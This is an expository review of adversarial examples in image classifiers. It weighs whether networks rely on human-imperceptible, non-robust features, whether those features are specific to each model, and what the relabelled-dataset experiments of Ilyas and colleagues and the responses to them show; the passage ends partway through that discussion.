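# Semantic and human-imperceptible features in image classifiers, and whether the imperceptible ones are model-specific

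## The hypothesis and the background it needs

An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture, usually with a confidence score. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. They are accurate, but they make a kind of mistake that no person would. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case. They added a faint speckled pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, a classifier from Google, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The pattern changed each value in the image by at most 0.007, which in GoogLeNet's number format is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the new one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

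One explanation is that the network relies both on features people also use, such as ears, wheels, or the outline of a cup, and on faint patterns that people cannot see or do not use. In this explanation, the speckle changed the faint patterns but not the panda's ears. A further hypothesis is that well-trained networks use mostly the same visible evidence, while the invisible evidence they use depends on each network's design and the random numbers it started from.

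### Images, features and networks

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why researchers quote changes in units of 1/255 of the full range. Most of the evidence comes from two collections of images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ship and frog. ImageNet, in the version most studies use, contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

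Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. A measure of how furry the picture looks is a feature, and so is the total brightness of every second column of pixels. In their two-class setting, a classifier is a set of features, a weight for each feature and a constant b:

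C(x) = sign( b + w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + … )

The classifier predicts one class if the weighted sum of the features is positive and the other if it is negative. Under this definition, the features in a deep network are the activations (output numbers) of the second-to-last layer, and the final layer supplies the weights. The definition does not involve people. A semantic feature responds to something people see and use to name the object, while an imperceptible feature responds to patterns that people cannot see or do not use.

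A network's weights start at random values, called its initialisation. Training then shows the network labelled images and adjusts every weight many thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the error. Nothing in this procedure favours features that people would recognise. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Training runs with different initialisations end with different weights, even when the data and the network's design are identical.

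A network's design, or architecture, stays fixed during training. In a fully connected network, every unit takes every number in the previous layer as input, so the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters and often only 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image, so each filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. Many convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which keep only the average or maximum of each small neighbourhood and discard fine detail. ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and GoogLeNet are all convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and combines information across them by attention, a set of weights that the network computes anew for each image. Some patterns reach the final layer more easily in one design than in another, so it is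 at least plausible that networks with different designs rely on different patterns.

### Changes too small to see

The speckle on the panda is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image computed to change a classifier's output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make AlexNet, an early convolutional network, give an image a label they had chosen. AlexNet classified a series of unrelated pictures, altered in this way, as "ostrich" every time. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065.

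Goodfellow and colleagues offered an arithmetical explanation for why such small changes to an image are enough. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, the weights have average size m, and an adversary may change each value by at most ε. The adversary can shift the score most by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε, which raises the score by ε·m·n. For a 224 by 224 colour image and an ε of 1/255, that is about 590 times the average weight. Randomly raising or lowering each value by the same amount would typically shift the score by only about one and a half times the average weight, because most of the changes cancel. Deep networks are not weighted sums of pixels, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one. For deep networks, they used the gradient, which records how the error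 responds to a slight change in each pixel value, to decide whether to raise or lower each value. They made the panda's speckle in a single step this way. The arithmetic explains the size of the effect, but not whether the speckle has anything to do with how gibbons look.

The limit ε is called the adversary's budget. A budget of 10/255 per pixel means that no colour value may change by more than 10 of its 255 steps, about 4% of the range. Other studies limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), for example, studies ImageNet models with L2 budgets of up to 3. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a budget of 3 allows a change of roughly 2/255 per value, although an adversary can concentrate the change in a few places. Both kinds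 of budget are only rough proxies for what people can see.

Adversarial training perturbs the training images within the budget to raise the network's error, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on the result. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and perturbed images equal weight. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A model trained adversarially is called a robust model, and one trained in the ordinary way is called a standard model. Robust models are usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that their gradients with respect to the input pixels line up with edges and other things people see, while those of standard models look like noise. Robust models are a useful contrast to standard ones because their training penalised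 reliance on anything a small change could overturn.

A perturbation computed to fool one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large fraction of their adversarial images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, different initial weights or entirely different training images. The rate of transfer between two models can depend on the direction. In one of their MNIST comparisons, digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a network with two layers of 200 units only 6.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% in the opposite direction.

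A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a classifier's answer on many different images. The simplest example is a Fourier pattern, a wave of light and dark stripes with one frequency and one direction. At low frequency it looks like broad bands of shading, and at the highest frequencies it alternates from one pixel to the next, like a very fine checkerboard. Any image is a weighted sum of such patterns, so an experimenter can measure a network's sensitivity to each one separately. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, did this by adding a single pattern to every image and recording the fool ratio, the share of images on which the answer changed. One pattern at 10/255 changed about 40% of the answers of various convolutional networks, and at 20/255 about 70%, although a person still sees the same object under a faint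 texture.

### The five claims

Sang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Adversarial Attack*, state the idea of two kinds of evidence plainly. People recognise images mainly by shape and contour, they write, and models can draw on further "non-semantic" features, much as birds and fish can use ultraviolet light that most primates cannot see. They add that researchers have reached no consensus on whether this extra information is real or an accumulation of random noise. The full hypothesis goes a good deal further than the ultraviolet comparison, and it contains five claims that could be true or false separately:

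1. Networks use features that people cannot see.
2. These features predict the label on new images.
3. Which of these features a network uses depends on its architecture.
4. Which of these features a network uses depends also on its initialisation.
5. Semantic features are largely shared between networks.

Claim 1 would hold and claim 2 would fail if a network reacted strongly to invisible patterns that carry no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues roughly accept the first two claims and reject the next two. They attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which help on ordinary images but stop helping once an adversary can alter the image slightly. They argue that perturbations transfer between models because these features belong to the data, so "any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features". If they are right, imperceptible features are as common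 to networks as ears and wheels are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests otherwise. It compared the image regions in which different classifiers are sensitive to attack, and found almost no similarity between standard classifiers but consistent similarity among robust ones.

### What "model-specific" can mean

A feature can be "model-specific" in two senses. It is architecture-specific if it appears in every training run of one design but not in other designs, for example if all ResNet-50s have it and no vision transformer does. It is run-specific if it differs between training runs of the same design, such as two ResNet-50s that started from different random weights. Someone who knows only a network's design could predict its architecture-specific features, but predicting its run-specific features would require access to that particular network.

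*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how far pairs of untrained vision networks agree on which images lie closest to one another. Networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights overlapped by 0.83 on average, and networks from different architecture families by about 0.54. So architecture matters much more than the random initial weights before training. Training changes every network so much that its trained and untrained versions hardly overlap, so these figures do not establish what trained networks share.

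Researchers also disagree about what unshared features are. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences between networks are systematic and follow from each network's constraints, including its architecture, training data and objective. It rejects the view that capable networks all converge on one best description of the world and that whatever they do not share is idiosyncratic error. If unshared features follow from constraints, two runs of the same design on the same data should have most of them in common, whereas if they are mostly error, they should vary from run to run. However, the paper also lists random initialisation among the sources of systematic difference, so run-specific features would not cleanly distinguish the two views.

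The word "uses" is also ambiguous. Two networks can respond differently to a perturbation because they compute different features, or because they compute the same features but weight them differently. Suppose two classifiers distinguish dogs from cats using one feature for ears and one for a faint stripe. The first adds the ear value to 0.2 times the stripe value, the second adds the two values at full strength, and each outputs "dog" if its total is positive. If both features equal +1, both classifiers output "dog". If an invisible change then lowers the stripe value to −2, the first total is 0.6, which is still "dog", but the second is −1, which is "cat". The perturbation doesn't transfer, even though both classifiers compute the same two features.

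Real networks can differ in this way. Klabunde and colleagues found that robust models disagree in their predictions more than the similarity of their internal activations would suggest. They traced the disagreement to the final layer, and retraining only that layer brought the models closer together. The distinction between features and weights depends on where one divides the network, since reweighting features in an early layer amounts to creating a new feature in a later one. Researchers usually divide it at the second-to-last layer.

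Agreement between models can also mislead. Dog ears and dog fur nearly always appear together, so a feature that responds to ears and one that responds to fur will have similar values on ordinary photographs, even though they are different functions. To distinguish them, Klabunde and colleagues start from a picture of something else and alter it until one model represents it almost exactly as it represents the dog. This altered picture, called an inverted image, contains the cues that model uses but not necessarily the others. If a second model does not represent it as a dog, the two models rely on different cues.

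### What each claim predicts

If networks use features that people cannot see, then people and networks should fail on different images. Sang and colleagues tested this by showing distorted pictures of letters to 77 online workers and a text-recognition network. Adversarial distortion greatly reduced the network's accuracy but barely affected the workers'. Heavy random noise had the opposite effect. AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) gives a more direct example. Pictures rebuilt from only their high-frequency components look nothing like the originals to a person, yet the network gives them the same labels. This happened on only about 600 images, which shows that such features exist but not that they dominate.

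Showing that a network is sensitive to a pattern is not enough to support Claim 2, because the pattern may carry no information. The claim predicts that a classifier whose only usable training signal is imperceptible will still beat guessing on new, unaltered images. This prediction is about average accuracy, so a feature can be useful across a collection and still mislead on some images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that point to the wrong class.

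Testing the effect of architecture requires keeping everything else fixed. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, find that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture. Two networks from different laboratories may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to their architectures. With data and training method fixed, claim 3 predicts larger differences between architectures than between repeated runs of one architecture. Under a stronger version of the claim, a researcher could work out a network's preferences from its architecture alone, before any training. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) try to do this in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, and describe the preferred directions they compute as a signature of each architecture.

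The simplest test to set up is the test of initialisation, which involves training one design twice on the same data and changing only the random starting weights. If claim 4 is right, the two networks will rely on noticeably different imperceptible features, and a perturbation computed on one will work less well on the other. However, this effect could be small. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), which compared 69 architectures, found that a new initialisation changed the similarity score less than a new architecture did.

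Claim 5 predicts that people can usually name a feature that turns up in many independently trained networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They scored each dimension of 162 models by how consistently it recurs in the other models, and asked people what the images that score highest on it have in common. The wider hypothesis also requires that people cannot name most of the features that few networks share. If many widely shared features turned out to be imperceptible, claim 5 could still hold, but the contrast between shared semantic features and model-specific imperceptible ones would not.

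## What counts as semantic and what counts as imperceptible

Whether a feature is semantic or imperceptible depends on how people perceive it, but few experiments on classifiers include human participants. Most researchers instead sort features by robustness, which a computer can calculate, and treat the non-robust features as the imperceptible ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, states that people generally cannot recognise non-robust features and describes this as a side effect of the features' brittleness. Non-robust features are often imperceptible, but the definition of robustness doesn't guarantee that they are.

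### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature f is then ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here x is an image, y is its label, and E is the average over all images. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means the feature predicts the class well. The highest possible average is 1.

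A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still tracks the label after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test with a ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so the adversary can make it correlate negatively with the correct label. The formulas depend on human judgment only in the researcher's choice of which changes to allow.

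Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes using two measurements of a picture. The first is the brightness of the middle, which is always 40 steps (out of 255) above or below normal. The second is a faint striped pattern in the background, with columns alternately 2 steps lighter and 2 steps darker than normal. Its sign depends on which columns are lighter. Brightness has the same sign as the label in 90% of pictures, and the stripe pattern does in 95%. Dividing brightness by 40 and the stripe measurement by 2 gives both a variance of 1, so the usefulness of brightness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8 and that of the stripes is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An adversary may change every pixel value by up to 4 steps.

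| Feature | Usefulness | Largest shift the adversary can cause | Worst-case usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.8 | 4/40 = 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Stripe | 0.9 | 4/2 = 2 | −1.1 |

A classifier that relied only on brightness would still be right 90% of the time under attack, while one that relied only on the stripe would fall from 95% accuracy to zero. But ordinary training would favour the stripe, because it predicts the label better on unaltered pictures.

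*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the subtraction in the last column works for any feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values. The feature's worst-case usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus the product of the budget and the feature's sensitivity. Sensitivity is high if small changes to the pixels move the feature a lot compared with how much it varies across the data. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget. With a budget of 1 step, the stripe's worst-case usefulness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it is robust. It becomes non-robust when the budget passes 1.8 steps.

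Goh looked for useful non-robust features among simple patterns that might separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, and found none. The high-frequency patterns were more fragile but also less useful. One way to make a useful non-robust feature was to add up many patterns that were each fragile and of little use.

The other way exposed a flaw in the definition. Suppose the picture also contains a second faint stripe, 2 steps strong, that is unrelated to the label. Adding its scaled value to the scaled brightness, and rescaling the sum, gives a feature with a usefulness of about 0.57 and a worst-case usefulness of about −0.92. The definition counts this as a useful non-robust feature, although its usefulness comes entirely from the brightness and its fragility almost entirely from the stripe. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that such mixtures could not explain their experiments with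 relabelled images. If the original networks had relied on such mixtures, the perturbations would have flipped only the stripe's part, and networks trained on the relabelled images would have failed on ordinary pictures.

Some perturbations may not involve useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) limits the term "feature" to functions statistically correlated with the data, and uses "adversarial bugs" for adversarial images that do not directly exploit any such feature.

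### Four distinctions that come apart

Discussions often treat four distinctions as one: robust or non-robust, visible or invisible, low or high frequency, and semantic or non-semantic. Robustness can be calculated once the perturbation budget is fixed. Visibility depends on the viewer and the viewing conditions. Frequency is a property of the pattern alone, and whether a pattern is semantic depends on how people use it when they name objects. Each case below is an exception to at least one of the usual pairings between these distinctions.

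| Pattern | Survives a small adversarial change? | Visible? | Frequency | Do people use it to name the object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tint of 2 steps across half the picture | No, at 4 steps per value | No | Low | No |
| Elephant skin on the shape of a cat | Yes, if its contrast is high | Yes | Mostly high | Rarely |
| The strokes that distinguish a 3 from a 5 | Yes at 4 steps per value; no if the adversary may rewrite 20 pixels | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
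| Stripes of 40 steps laid over a photograph | Yes, at 4 steps per value | Yes | High | No, except on something like a zebra |

The tint behaves the same way as the faint stripe in the worked example, because that calculation doesn't depend on frequency. Real classifiers can be sensitive to such patterns, depending on the data. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a classifier's output. For standard models, these were the high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but the low and middle ones on ImageNet. They also report that people cannot see low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets, but they support this with example images, not a test with viewers. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the frequency content of perturbations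 to the model's own frequency preferences as well as to the dataset.

Confusing "adversarial" with "high-frequency" has caused practical problems. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested leading defences for ImageNet models and found them roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models. The designers of these defences seem to have assumed that attacks would use high frequencies.

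Frequency is also a poor guide to what people use, because they rely on a band in the middle of the range. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to ImageNet photographs, one frequency band at a time, and measured how much 14 people and 76 networks could tolerate. People relied on a band one octave wide (its upper frequency is double its lower one). The networks' bands were two to four times as wide and extended both higher and lower. Noise outside the human band, such as strong stripes over a photograph, can be plainly visible without stopping people from recognising the object. Adversarial training widened the networks' bands further, so in this respect robust models are less like people than standard models are, even though their gradients look more meaningful.

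The elephant-skin example comes from a set of test pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People name the shape 99% of the time, while convolutional networks tend to name the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this test exaggerates the difference, because the texture fills the background as well as the object and because participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

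Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the images to reduce texture. By their measures, about half of the texture remained, so this result may understate how much the network uses it. When they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, the network kept 28% of its accuracy, compared with 76% for people. The same architecture with a more modern training procedure kept 62% in the shuffling test, so a difference between people and one network need not come from that network's architecture.

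Textures that people see but ignore do not fit the hypothesis neatly. They are imperceptible only in the loose sense that people do not use them to classify images, and a test based on small pixel changes will not detect them.

Conversely, some details that matter to people are small by an adversary's measure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and robust models still labelled it 3. When they automatically altered 100 digits by changing a limited number of pixels, people gave 55 of them a new label. One model had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 of the full range per pixel. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits that the researchers altered by hand within that limit. The problem is much less acute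 for photographs, where researchers usually allow changes of 4 or 8 steps, because a limit of 0.4 is about 100 steps. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

Sang and colleagues group several of these ideas under the term "non-semantic features", which they divide into two kinds. The first, "weak-structured information", is image content such as high frequencies and patterns that account for little of the variation in a picture. The second is non-robust features, which researchers find by attacking a trained model. A faint tint can belong to the second kind without belonging to the first, so searching for each kind may turn up different imperceptible features.

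Sang and colleagues say non-semantic features are exclusive to models, have a critical effect on a model's answers, and can serve as real features. "Exclusive to models" means that models can use them and people mostly cannot, not that each model has its own. Sang and colleagues cite the transfer of adversarial images between architectures as important evidence that the features are real, which fits better with models sharing them.

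### Small parts of visible things

A pattern could also look meaningless only because it is a fragment of something meaningful. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish a feature, which is a measurement that a network makes, from the pattern in the image that it responds to. They then describe three types of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns people can interpret, such as the shape of a whole dog.
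- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small, predictive parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

They hypothesize that many non-robust features are of Type B, and they call this entanglement. To test the hypothesis, they trained a classifier on relabelled adversarial images so that it would use only non-robust features. They then tested it on inverted images computed on a robust model, so that only the cues that model uses would carry over from the originals and only robust features would be informative. If the classifier's features were all of Type C, it should do no better than guessing on these images.

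On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the classifier scored 21% to 23% on images made with robust models. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, it scored 24% to 31%. Robust features that leaked into the classifier's training could have inflated these scores. As a control, Springer and colleagues trained a second classifier on images whose robust features consistently pointed to the wrong class, so any leakage should lower its score below chance. It still scored above chance, with 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the ImageNet classes.

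The ImageNet result is good evidence that Type B features exist. Accuracy in the CIFAR-10 control is barely above chance, although the control is designed to give a low estimate. Neither experiment rules out Type C features. The classifier scores 47% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and Type C features could explain much of the difference.

*Natural Jammers* also suggests that fine detail often affects a classifier's answer only in the picture it came from. Its main test set consists of 2,140 unaltered ImageNet pictures that a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong and a robust one gets right. Removing the high frequencies corrected the standard model's answer on 31.8% of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was wrong on every picture to begin with, and trimming only 2% from the edges also removes about a third of the pictures from the set. In a more informative test, transplanting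 the high frequencies from these pictures onto others carried over the wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases.

Entangled non-robust features could be model-specific even when they come from the same visible pattern. Springer and colleagues point out that one such pattern can have many small parts that predict the class equally well. One network might rely on the texture of a dog's nose and another on some other part of the same dog.

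### Recognisable shapes in perturbations

If non-robust features are parts of visible things, those things should be visible in adversarial perturbations. A single perturbation usually looks like noise, but Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found that averaging perturbations from many models reveals shapes. They used 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and 270 trained networks of various architectures. For each photograph, they made ten copies per network, added slightly different random noise to each copy, and computed a perturbation for it. They then averaged the photograph's 2,700 perturbations.

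The averaged perturbation for a shark showed a visible outline of the animal and was in effect a faint negative of it, which lowered the contrast of the parts that identify a shark. Menn and colleagues call this masking. They showed the averaged perturbations, without the photographs, to groups of twelve people and asked them to pick from the 20 classes. With one attack method, people chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, a network that was not among the 270, classified 56.0% of the same perturbations correctly, but only 5.5% of perturbations from a single model. People were not tested on single-model perturbations, so the evidence that these are unrecognisable comes from VGG-16.

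Averaging also made the perturbations more effective. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. A perturbation from a single ResNet-50, which changed every value by 2% of the full range, reduced this to 63.3%. An averaged perturbation of the same size reduced it to 13.2%. Keeping only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack method. Keeping only the part outside the outline, which covered a larger area, reduced it to between 61% and 69%.

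These results show that much of what perturbations have in common lies on the object and looks like it. Whether they also hold for an ordinary perturbation from one model depends on what the averaging removed. Suppose each model's perturbation consists of a part shared by all models and a model-specific part, and that the model-specific parts are unrelated to one another. Averaging over 270 models leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the model-specific part by a factor of about 16, the square root of 270. Even if the model-specific part were five times as strong as the shared part in each perturbation, it would be less than a third as strong in the average. Averaging over the ten noisy copies doesn't shrink the model-specific part further, because a feature that one network really uses will show up in all ten.

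Averaging perturbations across models would remove model-specific features even if they dominated every individual perturbation. Menn and colleagues regard most of what disappears as noise, along with gaps in the shapes that each model has learned, but their experiment cannot distinguish noise from model-specific features. The stronger attack cannot distinguish them either, because a perturbation that keeps only what 270 networks share should work well on another network whether the discarded parts were noise or model-specific features. A more direct test would subtract the shared part from one model's perturbation and check whether the remainder still fools that model.

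Some of what averaging removes may be recognisable. When the researchers computed perturbations to turn a hen into a cock, the average had a larger, redder crest. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the models' changes tended to cancel out. The earlier *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn and Lee, 2022) had given the reason, which is that there is more than one way to turn a car into a plane, and the way differs between networks. Features can therefore differ between models without being imperceptible.

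### What each kind of experiment measures

Only tests with people directly measure whether a feature is semantic, and these tests can measure different things. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people sorted images optimised for a network into twelve classes. They did well when the network was a robust ResNet-50 and relatively poorly when it was a standard one. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected people's descriptions of individual features and scored both how confident people were and how accurate their descriptions were. Confidence and accuracy did not always match, so people may be wrong about a feature that seems easy to name.

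Experiments that train a network on relabelled adversarial images measure whether features are useful and non-robust, as Ilyas and colleagues define those terms, at the perturbation budget the researchers chose. Adding Fourier patterns to images measures how sensitive a network is to a particular frequency and direction, but not whether the pattern is useful. Whether people can see the pattern depends on its strength. Other studies measure which directions an architecture learns most easily, but a direction can be easy to learn without being useful in real photographs.

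Scores such as CKA measure how similarly two networks respond to a set of images, without separating robust from non-robust features. Inverted images narrow the comparison to the cues that one of the models uses, but do not by themselves show whether people use those cues too. Transfer measures whether two models are vulnerable to the same small change. This may happen because they share a useful non-robust feature, give similar weight to a fragment of something visible, or have the same bug.

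## Whether imperceptible patterns carry real information about the class

If claim 2 is right, a network should be able to learn to classify ordinary images from training images in which every feature people can see is useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building several altered versions of CIFAR-10, and most later work on claim 2 repeats their experiments or disputes what the results mean.

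### Keeping only the features one model uses

The first two datasets consist of inverted images. For each training picture, say a ship, Ilyas and colleagues took another picture at random, say a frog. They altered the frog in 1,000 small steps to match the ship's activations in a trained model's second-to-last layer, then labelled the result "ship". Because the starting pictures were random, what remains of the frog is unrelated to the label on average. The information about the label comes from the changes made to match the ship's activations.

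They made one set with a robust model and one with a standard model. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images, both unaltered and under attack at two L2 budgets.

| Training images and method | Unaltered test images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
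| Set made with the robust model, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Set made with the standard model, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last row bears most directly on claim 2. The pictures in that set tend to look like the frog and not the ship, yet a network trained on them named almost 88% of ordinary pictures correctly. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the original model, so the pictures didn't just encode one network's weights. However, the procedure didn't limit the total change to each picture, so the useful part may have been visible. When the researchers used random noise as the starting picture, accuracy fell to 45.6% for the standard model's set but only to 84.1% for the robust model's. They suggest that the noise-based pictures were too unlike ordinary ones.

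The third row supports a different point, that a network's vulnerability comes from the data as well as the training method, but later tests weakened it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used a stronger collection of attacks called AutoAttack and measured 18.9% accuracy at the L2 budget of 0.5. With a budget of 4/255 per value and a source model trained against that kind of change, they measured about 12%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 61.6% accuracy for an adversarially trained network and 2.0% for one trained on the robust set, both at 8/255. It attributes the difference to non-robust features that survive in the set. When the researchers repeated the inversion using the network trained on the robust set, the new images looked like their starting images, much as they do with a standard model. This fits the entanglement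 that Springer and colleagues describe. If a robust feature is made up of many small non-robust ones, a dataset cannot contain the robust feature without also containing them.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The relabelled datasets do limit the change to each picture. Ilyas and colleagues made them as follows:

1. Train a standard classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture. In the random-target set, the target is any class with equal probability. In the next-class set, it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every deer gets "dog".
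3. Compute a perturbation, with an L2 budget of 0.5, that makes the classifier output the target.
4. Replace the picture's correct label with the target.
5. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each number by about 2/255. To a person, the next-class set looks like ordinary photographs with every label wrong. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, using a budget of 3.

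| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary nine-class ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures are safer evidence than the ImageNet ones, which are harder to interpret because the nine classes are very unequal in size. They combine 203 of the original ImageNet classes, of which 118 are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time unless the test set was balanced.

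A network can learn correct answers from wrong labels, as the earlier example shows. In that example, the robust brightness feature matches the class in 90% of pictures and the non-robust stripe matches it in 95%. Suppose the original classifier relies on the stripe. The adversary flips the stripe wherever necessary to make the classifier give the wrong answer, then changes the label to match that answer. In the new dataset, the stripe always matches the label, while brightness matches it only 10% of the time. A new network could learn to use either feature. If it uses the stripe, it will be right on 95% of ordinary pictures, because the stripe has the same meaning there. If it uses brightness, it will have learned the rule backwards and be right on only 10%.

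If the stripe were unrelated to the class and the original classifier reacted to it by accident, the perturbed dataset would look the same, and the new network could learn the stripe rule just as easily. But the rule would be right on only half of ordinary pictures, the same as guessing between two classes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore distinguishes the two explanations. The 43.7% is strong evidence that at least some of the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

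A control experiment makes it unlikely that this result was an accident of the procedure. Ilyas and colleagues remade the two datasets with perturbations computed on a robust model, whose predictions mostly stay the same under such small changes. The network trained on the next-class version scored 5.8% on ordinary pictures, below chance. When the researchers also shifted the test labels by one class, it scored 65.5%, so it had learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong names. With perturbations from the standard model, the corresponding scores were 43.7% and 16.2%, so that network had learned mostly from the perturbations, even though it could have learned from the visible objects.

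Years of reuse might have made the original test set unrepresentative, so the researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures that other researchers collected. The next-class network scored 44% and the random-target network 55%.

Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the experiment works equally well in reverse, because the names of the classes are arbitrary. Someone who imperceptibly changed every training picture but left all the labels correct could make the trained network classify cats as birds and dogs as deer 43.7% of the time.

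### Visible features in the perturbations

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published Nakkiran's article and several other responses, together with replies from the original researchers. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned the random-target set. A perturbation too small to turn a cat into a dog may still make the cat look very slightly more like a dog, and a new network could learn from that faint trace of a visible feature. Goh estimated that such leakage explains at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

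In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that this can happen and explain it with a calculation. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can change it by 0.1. Each image is given a random label, so the feature is at first unrelated to the labels. The attack then moves each image toward its label. Cats labelled "cat" now have the value 1.1 and cats labelled "dog" have 0.9, while dogs labelled "cat" have −0.9 and dogs labelled "dog" have −1.1. The feature is now slightly higher on average when the label is "cat", and a network can learn the correct rule from this difference.

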